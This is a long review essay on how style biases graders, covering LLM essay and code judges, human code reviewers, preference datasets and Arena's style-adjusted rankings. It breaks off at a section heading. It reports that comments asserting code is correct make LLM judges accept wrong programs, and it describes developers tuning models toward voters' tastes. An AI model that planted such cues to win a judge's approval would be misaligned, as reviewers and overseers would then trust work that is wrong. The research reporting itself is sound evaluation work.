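Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether style affects the marks a language model gives for content. They wrote 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and a good answer to each in standard academic English. They then rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language (one solution to an equation ended "divide by 2 and boom x = 4"), and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

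Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalize grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English, but they still did so when grading essays.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
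| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Llama also penalized informal essays very consistently. They lost an average of 1.90 points, more than four times the standard deviation of the losses, so nearly all of them must have lost at least a point.

Answers to the short Python programming tasks lost almost no points, and none of the differences was significant. This result doesn't cover how model judges treat the style of code itself. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. Llama deducted an average of 0.35 points from informal answers, but the deductions varied so much that a few answers probably lost several points while most lost none.

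Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. A model can check that x = 4 is right however casually a student writes it, but an essay has no single right answer to check. The mathematics result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both models gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers, which left little room for differences, and their mathematics scores had essentially no correlation with the scores the researchers had assigned.

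With 20 questions per subject, the study can detect large effects but could easily miss small ones. The researchers wrote the answers, which may differ from students' answers, and set the reference scores. Those scores ranged from 7 to 10, so the study measures how many marks good answers lose because of style but, with no bad answers in good prose, provides little evidence of how many marks bad answers might gain.

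The main doubt is whether the rewritten essays still made the same arguments. An essay's argument depends on its qualifications and connecting words, so slang can change it more easily than it can change an equation. Replacing "this may reduce employment in some industries" with "this kills jobs" changes the claim as well as the register, and a grader of content should notice. Jadhav and colleagues say they kept the content constant but report no check by independent readers. The grammar errors probably changed the arguments least, because most of the wording could stay the same. The losses of 0.60 and 0.30 are therefore safer estimates of the penalty for style alone, and part of the larger losses may reflect changes in content.

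Walsh and Ivan got very different results with open-ended answers to a test that describes a difficult situation at work or in class and asks students what they would do. In their system, models from the GPT-5 series check each answer for specific behaviors, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The average score for 545 unaltered answers was 3.11.

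Rewriting the answers in language simple enough for a third-grader lowered the average only to 2.89. Randomly changing 30 percent of the characters, which made the text barely legible, lowered it to 2.98. Adding a second copy of the answer, a trick that had worked on older engines, lowered it to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence that promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised the average slightly, to 3.28, though this sentence arguably adds some relevant content. Rewriting the answers in more complex language raised it to 3.22, but randomly changing 10 percent of the characters raised it to 3.21, so differences of this size probably mean little.

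Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system, but their results suggest that open-ended questions don't have to produce a large style penalty. The system checks for specific behaviors, whereas the models in the study by Jadhav and colleagues judged overall essay quality. The models also differ, and newer ones may be better at disregarding errors in the writing. Finding out which difference matters would require giving the same model the same answers with vague and with specific criteria.

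### Do model judges show more halo than people?

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model judges with trained people. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and tests before collecting data. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, each several times.

Marks for different traits correlate even without a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at many things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality, each judge's strictness and each trait's difficulty, and measured halo as the correlation that remained between the traits.

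In the planned comparison, the judges' average halo was 0.26 and that of trained human graders was 0.15, which narrowly met the study's criterion for greater halo in the judges. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the human one from English essays graded on different criteria. When the judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the human graders, they showed less halo than the humans did. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other set, the median judge had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

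Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that model judges have more halo than trained human graders, but he doesn't conclude that they have less and leaves the question open. He ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result. The measure is also unstable. The same human graders had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when he analyzed them alone and between 0.36 and 0.59 with the judges included.

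When six of the cheaper judges scored each trait in a separate request instead of scoring all traits at once, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Averaging a judge's repeated scores for the same trait made the score more stable but not more accurate.

Halo in this sense means that the marks move together, which doesn't prove that style is moving them. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the cause inside 25 small base models. They took good essays from an English test, made versions that were worse in one respect, such as grammar or cohesion, and recorded the models' internal activity on both. For each trait, the average difference in activity between the two versions gives a direction. They then added one of these directions to a model's activity while it scored an essay and measured how the score changed.

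Adding the direction that matched an essay's damaged trait beat adding a mismatched one by less than 0.01 points, or about 2 percent of its effect. If a model judged the traits separately, the grammar direction should have helped an essay with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction did. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest general influence on the score. The models hadn't been through preference training, so annotators' choices can't have caused this pattern. But they had learned from text written by people, and Huang and colleagues can't say whether the pattern reflects the human halo effect or comes from the models themselves.

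These models were also poor graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human marks. Each direction came from at most 12 pairs of essays, and damaging an essay's spelling can also damage its grammar. The result gives reason to doubt that a model's separate score for content is free of style, but it does not measure how current judges behave.

### From grading essays to comparing answers

Annotators of chatbot answers do a similar job to essay graders, but with different instructions. Many of the graders in these experiments were supposed to ignore style, so any effect of spelling on their content marks was a mistake. Annotators usually judge which answer is better overall, so they can properly give credit for clear writing. A halo effect occurs when clear writing also makes them think the answer is more accurate.

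Chatbot answers also rarely contain misspellings and are never handwritten, so the largest effects in the grading experiments have little direct bearing on them. Vocabulary, length and stock phrases matter more, but the evidence on these is less clear. Vocabulary had a strong halo effect in the study of 200 trainees, but that study did not alter any texts. Longer texts received higher marks from professionals and lower marks from trainees. The typing experiments suggest that graders' expectations matter too, so annotators who read polished answers all day may come to penalize plain ones.

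Some grader biases don't affect which of two answers a grader chooses. Sunkavalli's judges differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale when marking the same essays, but a judge that takes the same number of points off both answers still chooses the same one. A halo effect does bias the choice, because it helps only one answer.

An effect as large as the one for spelling would be more than enough to influence training. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a stylistic advantage of 0.38 standard deviations. If an annotator's ratings of the two vary independently and as much as the graders' marks did, the favored answer wins about 61 percent of the time. In the earlier example of the three jokes, a 54 percent preference with a weak penalty was enough to make the rarest joke almost disappear. The actual preference could be stronger than 61 percent, because a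 person who reads two answers side by side judges both equally strictly, which removes some of the noise. It could also be weaker, because two polished answers differ less in style than a clean essay and one full of errors.

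## Code review: what human and model reviewers respond to

With code, unlike essays, researchers can check a reviewer's opinion against a fact, because they can run the program.

Most software teams use code review, in which a colleague reads each change to the code before it goes into the product. The reviewer's job is a lot like an annotator's, because both decide whether someone else's work is good enough, usually with limited time.

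### What human reviewers comment on

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. They separated functional defects, which could make the program fail, from evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77 percent of the defects found by the company's reviewers and 85 percent of those found by the students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio of evolvability to functional defects, about 75 to 25, for more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects.

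Indentation, blank lines and other layout problems accounted for only about a tenth of the evolvability defects, or roughly 8 percent of all the real defects. The other evolvability defects concerned names, comments and code structure, such as a function in the wrong place or a branch that never runs.

The proportions also don't show that the reviewers overlooked errors. The programmers had tested their code before the review, so they had already removed many functional defects. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers would need to know how many errors were left.

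In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared what programmers at Microsoft wanted from reviews with what they got. Of 873 programmers who answered a survey, 44 percent said their main reason for doing reviews was to find defects. But in a sample of 570 review comments, only 14 percent were about defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Most of the comments on defects pointed out small logical errors, and only five concerned security.

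The survey also suggests why. Programmers said that finding defects requires a deeper understanding of a change than any other goal of review. Someone who doesn't know the part of the product being changed can still comment on formatting, and several interviewees complained that reviewers do this to avoid harder work. One senior developer recalled quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed security problems. These recollections don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that reviewers rely more on surface features when they understand less, which would also apply to an annotator judging answers outside their field.

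### Why convention matters in code

Programming languages leave many choices open, such as how to indent a line or name a variable. Teams settle these choices with conventions, and *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) found that about a third of code reviews include feedback on following them.

Reviewers have good reason to pay attention to layout, because inconsistent layout can hide a serious error. In Apple's code for checking that a website is genuine, someone repeated a line and indented it as though it ran only under a certain condition. The line always ran, so the code skipped the check.

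Readable code also saves time later. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment with two versions of a system that did the same thing, one of them badly structured. Adding features to that version took 28 percent longer, and fixing errors took 36 percent longer. In another experiment, readers did best on comprehension tests when code was indented two or four spaces, and worse with none or six.

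NUS Computing's *Can I Touch Your Code?* describes a study of 1,817 JavaScript projects in which those with less consistent style made less technical progress. This is a correlation, and poor management may cause both problems.

A reviewer is often right to ask for a conventional name, even if the program already works. But neither an unconventional name nor a tidy layout shows whether the program works.

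### Contributions that look unlike the project

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to measure how closely contributions to open-source projects resembled each project's existing code. Rejected contributions were significantly less similar to that code than accepted ones, and less similar contributions were also more likely to receive a thorough review.

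Of the code review studies, this one comes closest to testing for typicality bias, because it uses a language model to measure familiarity. However, it measures resemblance to one project, whereas Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the probability of a text under a general base model.

More experienced contributors also wrote code more similar to the project's existing code. They may have learned what reviewers accept, much as a policy learns what a reward model scores highly. But the same correlation would appear if people whose code didn't fit left the project.

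The effect of style seems to be small. In *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019) compared 50,092 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 117 Java projects with the style of the files they changed, using 37 criteria such as line length and the use of tabs. After accounting for other factors, such as the size of the change, they found that pull requests with inconsistent style were slightly less likely to be accepted and took slightly longer to resolve.

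In *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?*, Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2020) ran a standard checking tool on about 36,000 pull requests in 28 Java projects. The 4.7 million flaws it flagged did not help predict which pull requests the projects accepted.

The two results may be compatible. Lenarduzzi and colleagues judged code by general rules of good code, whereas Zou and colleagues compared each change with the code around it. A change that breaks a general rule in the same way as the rest of the file counts as a flaw in the first study and as consistent in the second. If reviewers mostly want new code to match the existing code, only the second measure would detect this preference.

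None of these three studies can show whether reviewers misjudged working code because it looked unfamiliar. Such code may come from beginners who also make more errors, or it may do something the project doesn't want.

### Human preference beside test results

Tests can help separate these possibilities. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source projects, and automated tests check each fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed fixes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for variation in their decisions.

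The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers gave three kinds of reason for rejecting code: poor quality, which included style; damage to other parts of the code; and basic functional errors. Many of the rejections were for functional errors, so the overall result doesn't prove that people reject working code over its style. Some fixes passed the tests and were still wrong because a test suite only checks the cases its writers thought of. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

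Neither test results nor people's preferences are enough on their own as a reward signal. Training a model only on test results doesn't reward it for writing code that others can maintain. Training on people's preferences does, but it also rewards whatever else reviewers happen to like.

*SWE-IF* (2025) supports the idea that people want code that works and is written the way they asked. It measured how often code from 31 models worked and how well each model followed instructions about how to write the code, rather than what it should do. A combination of the two measures predicted human preference much better than either did alone. But the comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show whether people would choose a tidy program that is wrong over an untidy one that is right.

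People can choose better between two programs if they see them run. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) runs the programs when collecting human preferences, so voters can judge the results as well as the code. This should reduce the influence of style, though a voter who tries only the obvious inputs will still miss rarer errors.

When two programs do the same thing, choosing between them is a matter of preference. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) asked models which of two such programs they would choose in daily work as a software engineer, and their answers were inconsistent. A developer who used these models as judges might therefore add noise to the training signal, along with any consistent preference for one style.

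### How superficial changes affect model judges

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of style in code. The researchers took programs that people had submitted to beginner-level programming contests in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 problems, for a total of 2,000 programs. They removed the existing comments and asked six models whether each program was correct.

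They then made six changes that did not affect what the programs do. Four added comments: one asserted that the code was correct, one implied an expert author, one implied a beginner, and one misdescribed the task. The fifth replaced variable names with random strings of letters, and the sixth added an unused function.

The table shows the share of Python programs that two of the judges accepted as correct. The columns for wrong programs give the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that a judge accepts as correct.

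| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 64% | 19% |
| Comment asserting correctness | 92% | 49% | 83% | 35% |
| Comment implying an expert | 85% | 39% | 63% | 19% |
| Random variable names | 87% | 45% | 73% | 31% |
| Unused function | 78% | 33% | 61% | 20% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 80% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
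| Comment misdescribing the task | 61% | 18% | 49% | 15% |

A comment asserting that the code was correct made every judge more lenient, especially the two open Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B's false positive rate on Python programs rose from 17 to 42 percent. A comment that misdescribed the task made the judges stricter in nearly every case, while a comment hinting that the author was an expert had little effect.

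These changes mostly made GPT-4o more or less likely to accept any program, whether correct or wrong. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs was 48 points on the unaltered code and stayed between 43 and 51 points after every change. Such a shift does the most harm when only the wrong program in a comparison has a comment saying that it is correct. Given one correct and one wrong Python program, and assuming its two verdicts are independent, GPT-4o would accept only the correct one 53 percent of the time. Adding the comment to the wrong program would lower this to 43 percent.

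Most of the comments contain claims, so they are not really style. "This code works" is a worthless claim, but it is still a claim. A false description of the task is a flaw that human reviewers would want fixed, although it isn't evidence that the program fails. Only the new variable names and the unused function change the code without adding a claim about it.

Using random strings as variable names, which is about as unconventional as names can be, made the judges more lenient in 80 percent of cases, the opposite of what typicality bias predicts. The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 4.3 points. Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge Python programs. One-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and its leniency increased with length.

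Moon and colleagues suggest that the judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that random names make errors harder to find, and that a judge accepts a program when it finds no error. This would raise acceptance more for wrong programs than for correct ones, since only wrong programs contain errors. The published figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this explanation in all four languages reported in the main results. With random names in C++, Claude's acceptance rate rose 13 points for wrong programs but only 4 points for correct ones. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't show the same pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation.

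Length may also matter. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect, but when Moon and colleagues added eight, Gemini's false positive rate rose from 37 to 53 percent. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

Larger models were not reliably less affected by these changes. The comment misdescribing the task shifted accuracy by an average of 21 points for GPT-4o and 16 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It shifted accuracy by 19 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 12 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the comment asserting correctness had a somewhat larger effect on the small Llama model (29 points) than on the large one (25). Larger models may interpret comments more accurately without being better at disregarding misleading ones.

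Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. The comment misdescribing the task then had much less effect, but the comment asserting correctness still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points and of wrong programs by 7. Overall accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 72 to 67 percent.

### Evidence from 2026

Moon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind current ones. Two studies from 2026 tested newer judges, but neither repeated the experiment.

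In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one good and one bad. They kept the code the same and varied only a note describing each answer, such as one saying it was written by a well-known model. Several kinds of note made the judges more likely to choose the answer the note favored, which raised accuracy when that answer was the good one and lowered it sharply when it was the bad one. A GPT-based judge's accuracy changed most when the notes described one answer as richly formatted, with engaging trivia, and the other as plain. With these notes, its accuracy at choosing between sets of software tests fell from 77 to 63 percent.

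The formatting notes may have had this effect because they were part of the judge's instructions, and a judge could reasonably treat anything in its instructions as relevant. The experiment shows that judges are easy to steer, but not necessarily that they prefer conventional code.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that LLM judges often reject unaltered code that works. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no, and 73 percent when also asked to explain and fix any problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the rate rose from 26 to 36 percent.

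Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections. In 48 percent, the model claimed a logic error that didn't exist, and in another 14 percent it cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about readability were rare. This counts against the idea that judges reject working code mainly because of its style, but a stated reason can omit what actually led to the verdict. Moon and colleagues used a better test, comparing verdicts on the same program before and after a change.

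### Why short programming answers lost almost no marks

These results seem to conflict with those of Jadhav and colleagues, whose model graders took almost no points off short Python answers for grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. The two experiments differ in several ways.

One difference between the studies is what the researchers changed. Slang in an answer to a programming task can change only the comments and explanations, and it adds no claim about whether the code works. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, the changes with the largest effects added such claims or misstated the task. Neither study tested a change of register alone on the contest programs.

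Difficulty probably matters too, because a judge that can easily see whether a program works has little need for other cues. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for a plain yes or no, it accepted only about 2 to 4 percent of the faulty programs in two sets of short, basic problems, and 11 percent in a third set, of classic algorithms with subtle bugs. In Moon and colleagues' tests, it accepted 37 percent of wrong contest programs in Python. The prompts and the bugs differed, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the contest programs were clearly much harder for it to judge.

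Another reason is that Jadhav and colleagues' study included few good answers. Random variable names changed the verdict on about 4 programs in 100. A style change with the same effect would change the verdict on fewer than one of the study's 20 programming answers.

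## Preference records: what annotators and voters choose

In the grading and code experiments, researchers edited a text and measured how the verdict changed. Records of people's choices contain no such edits, so researchers have to use statistics to separate preferences for style from preferences for quality.

### An estimate of typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which answer in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The only input was the difference in average log-probability per token,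 and its coefficient is α, the weight on familiarity in the score. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

When the two answers in a pair differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the typical token in one is about 1.8 times as probable as in the other. At that difference, the more typical answer has a 59 or 60 percent chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

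Zhang and colleagues repeated the fit on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness ratings as a second input. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49. But the answers in this larger set differed about twice as much in typicality, so a difference of one standard deviation gave the more typical answer about a 64 percent chance of being preferred.

Answers with the same correctness rating can differ in accuracy. HelpSteer rates correctness from 0 to 4, and two answers rated 3 can contain different numbers of small errors. If the more typical answer tends to have fewer errors, α includes some reward for accuracy and overstates the bias. But if smooth wording raises the correctness rating through a halo effect, the smoother answer in a matched pair may be less accurate, and α would understate the bias.

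Typical text may also be better in ways that a correctness rating doesn't measure. The base model calculates an answer's probability given the prompt, so an answer that drifts off topic or becomes incoherent halfway through is less probable, and annotators are right to find it less helpful. HelpSteer rates coherence separately, so matching pairs on coherence as well would be an easy further test. The fit doesn't control for length either. Later words are usually easier to predict than earlier ones, which raises the average for long answers, and annotators may like long answers for other reasons.

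Annotators rate typical answers as more helpful, probably in part because they prefer a familiar style, but the 0.57 figure does not isolate the effect of that preference.

The formula for γ, the sharpening exponent, needs a weight for whole answers, but 0.57 is a per-token weight. Using it unchanged with β at 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, and a model trained with that γ would nearly always give its most common answer. If all the answers are the same length, α is 0.57 divided by that length in tokens. With β still at 0.1, γ is then only about 1.03 for answers of 200 tokens and about 1.3 for jokes of 20 tokens. For the jokes, it rises to about 2.4 if β is 0.02. On this reading, the bias that Zhang and colleagues measured could noticeably narrow a model's jokes but would have little effect on its essays.

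They also checked four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more probable than the rejected one in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparison doesn't hold correctness constant. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so those pairs aren't evidence of what people like. The rates were generally higher with larger base models, perhaps because their probabilities more accurately reflect what readers find familiar. But larger models also tend to encode more facts, so a preference for true answers could produce the same trend.

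### Lists and jargon in training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted visible features in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. An answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5 percent of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without jargon 54.4 percent of the time.

If the answers differed in no other way, the Bradley–Terry formula would convert these rates into a reward of 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. Even 0.18 points is enough to matter when the KL penalty is weak. But lists and jargon often accompany real quality, so the counts alone can't be used to determine how much of either reward is due to the feature itself.

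It is also unclear whose preferences these are. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the choices to human annotators, but Skywork combines several datasets, and Zhang and colleagues say its labels come from a mix of sources.

Counting one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on context. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on conversations from a dataset that Anthropic released, and gave the models four extra measurements, including each answer's length and whether it was a refusal. Each measurement had a weak effect by itself, but combinations influenced the preferences the models learned. For example, if annotators preferred long explanations but short refusals, an overall count could show almost no preference for length.

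### How Arena adjusts for style

The best-known public record of preferences comes from Arena (first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Its voters are volunteers who ask whatever they like, so they resemble a chatbot's users more than a company's annotators do.

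Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one strength for all its battles instead of scoring each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group then running the site added style to the calculation. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

log(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + c × d

Here d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, rescaled so that its coefficient c can be compared with those of other features. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates c and all the strengths together from the votes. LMSYS treated the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages the same way, and published these coefficients.

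| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer wins about 56 percent of the time. An answer with the same advantage in lists wins less than 51 percent of the time.

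The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. Answers with lists tend to be long, so a regression that ignores length attributes some of its effect to lists. The length coefficient may likewise include the effect of something LMSYS didn't measure, such as thoroughness.

The method gives each model its own strength parameter, so a good model that always writes long answers doesn't by itself make length look valuable. The length coefficient depends on how a model's results change when it writes more or less than usual compared with its opponents. But longer answers may also have better content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It called the analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

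Adjusting for these small effects moved some models a long way in the overall ranking.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The ranks move so much because many models are almost tied. On the usual chess-like rating scale, a coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points. In an example ranking from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's scoring software, five neighboring models lie within 14 points.

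The adjustment removes the average benefit of length whether the extra words were padding or useful explanation, so a model that is thorough for good reason loses points too. A lower rank after the adjustment therefore doesn't prove that voters had overrated the model. The model's remaining strength still includes whatever voters liked about its answers that the regression left out, so it doesn't measure correctness either.

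Tone is one such quality. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of answers, then added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat merely negative ones, probably because some people ask chatbots to insult them and enjoy the insults. In the full regression, length still had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficients for tone were no larger than about 0.04 in either direction, and emojis had almost no effect.

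Arena's *FAQ* explains that it still adjusts for style, but not in every ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena dropped this adjustment for models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added a new group of votes, cast when the site turned an ongoing chat into a battle, and corrected for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

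Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents partly on what users do, such as downloading a file, trying again or objecting. A user who downloads a file presumably wants to use it, so a download may be better evidence than a vote. But the user may download a file that looks right and only later find that it is wrong.

### The dispute over Llama 4

Statistical adjustment matters more when developers tune models for the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's ranking. After users questioned the result, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the version that the public could download,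 and changed its policies.

When Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone, the experimental model and Grok-3 were among the models that dropped in rank, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Some of the experimental model's success was therefore associated with measurable features of style and tone. This doesn't show that its answers were less accurate than its rivals', and Meta may have changed more than the model's style.

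*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised the broader objection that developers could test unreleased models privately and report scores selectively. A developer that tries many variants and publishes the one with the most votes is in effect training on those votes, even if it never fits a reward model. Small differences in style between the variants are enough for this selection to favor the style that voters like.

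Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. According to its policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), it still gives developers conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help them improve their models. This data is as useful for learning what voters like as it is for fixing mistakes.

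### Whose conventions count

Votes and ratings also depend on who gives them. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five datasets in which 101 people had judged stories by human writers and AI models. Some readers preferred the AI stories far more often than others did.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writer | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small model | 58% |
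| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| Literary critics and scholars | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Critics and professional writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The table doesn't prove that expertise causes the difference, because the experts also read much better human writers. Marco and colleagues therefore measured 17 features of every story, trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them, and grouped readers by which features mattered most. Most lay readers fell into a group for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most, while most experts fell into one for whom variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion mattered more. The grouping didn't use any information about the readers' backgrounds.

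One feature, a story's probability under a language model, bears on typicality bias. It mattered about equally to the two groups, but not always in the direction that the bias would predict. The *New Yorker* stories, which experts nearly always preferred, were much less predictable than the AI stories. Among the stories that the literature students judged, the human ones tended to be more predictable than the AI ones, though there were only five human stories. If experts prefer surprising prose and other readers don't, a single α for all annotators averages over people with different tastes.

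In a later experiment, reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had experts and lay readers judge the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programs in creative writing. They and three AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers and 131 lay readers then chose the better-written passage from each pair without knowing who or what had written it, and no writer judged their own work. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

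When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of 150 pairs. Lay readers preferred it in 44 percent, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. Expertise therefore affects which passage readers prefer even when the texts are the same, at least with these models from 2024.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The experts now preferred the AI passage in 62 percent of 90 pairs, and lay readers preferred it in 69 percent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which experts had recognized AI writing. Experts, then, like the conventions of literary fiction, which a model can also learn, and don't simply prefer unconventional text.

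The judges' explanations support the same conclusion. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, and one complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts more often discussed the narrator's point of view or the effect of a particular image. But one expert, after learning that they had chosen AI passages, admitted to looking mainly for readability.

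The experts also agreed with each other more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67 on writing quality and the lay readers between 0.07 and 0.22. When annotators agree this little, most of their individual tastes cancel out in a reward model trained on all their choices, leaving the taste they share. These lay readers probably shared a liking for prose that is easy to read.

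Hiring experts would give a developer a more consistent signal, but not necessarily a more accurate one. These experts were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly trained in similar programs, so they may agree partly because they learned the same conventions. When experts judge fiction, there may be no correct answer to compare their judgments with. Medical and legal questions do have correct answers, and an expert's main advantage there is being able to check them. The ranking for expert questions that Arena introduced in November 2025 doesn't provide that advantage, because it selects the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most specialized reasoning without considering whether the voters can judge the answers.

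## Controlled tests of reward models and model judges

Researchers can test a reward model the way they tested essay graders, by editing an answer and measuring how much the score changes. Unlike a human grader, a reward model gives the same text essentially the same score every time, so even a tiny difference in score comes from the edit. It is hard, however, to edit only the style.

### Writing two versions of one answer

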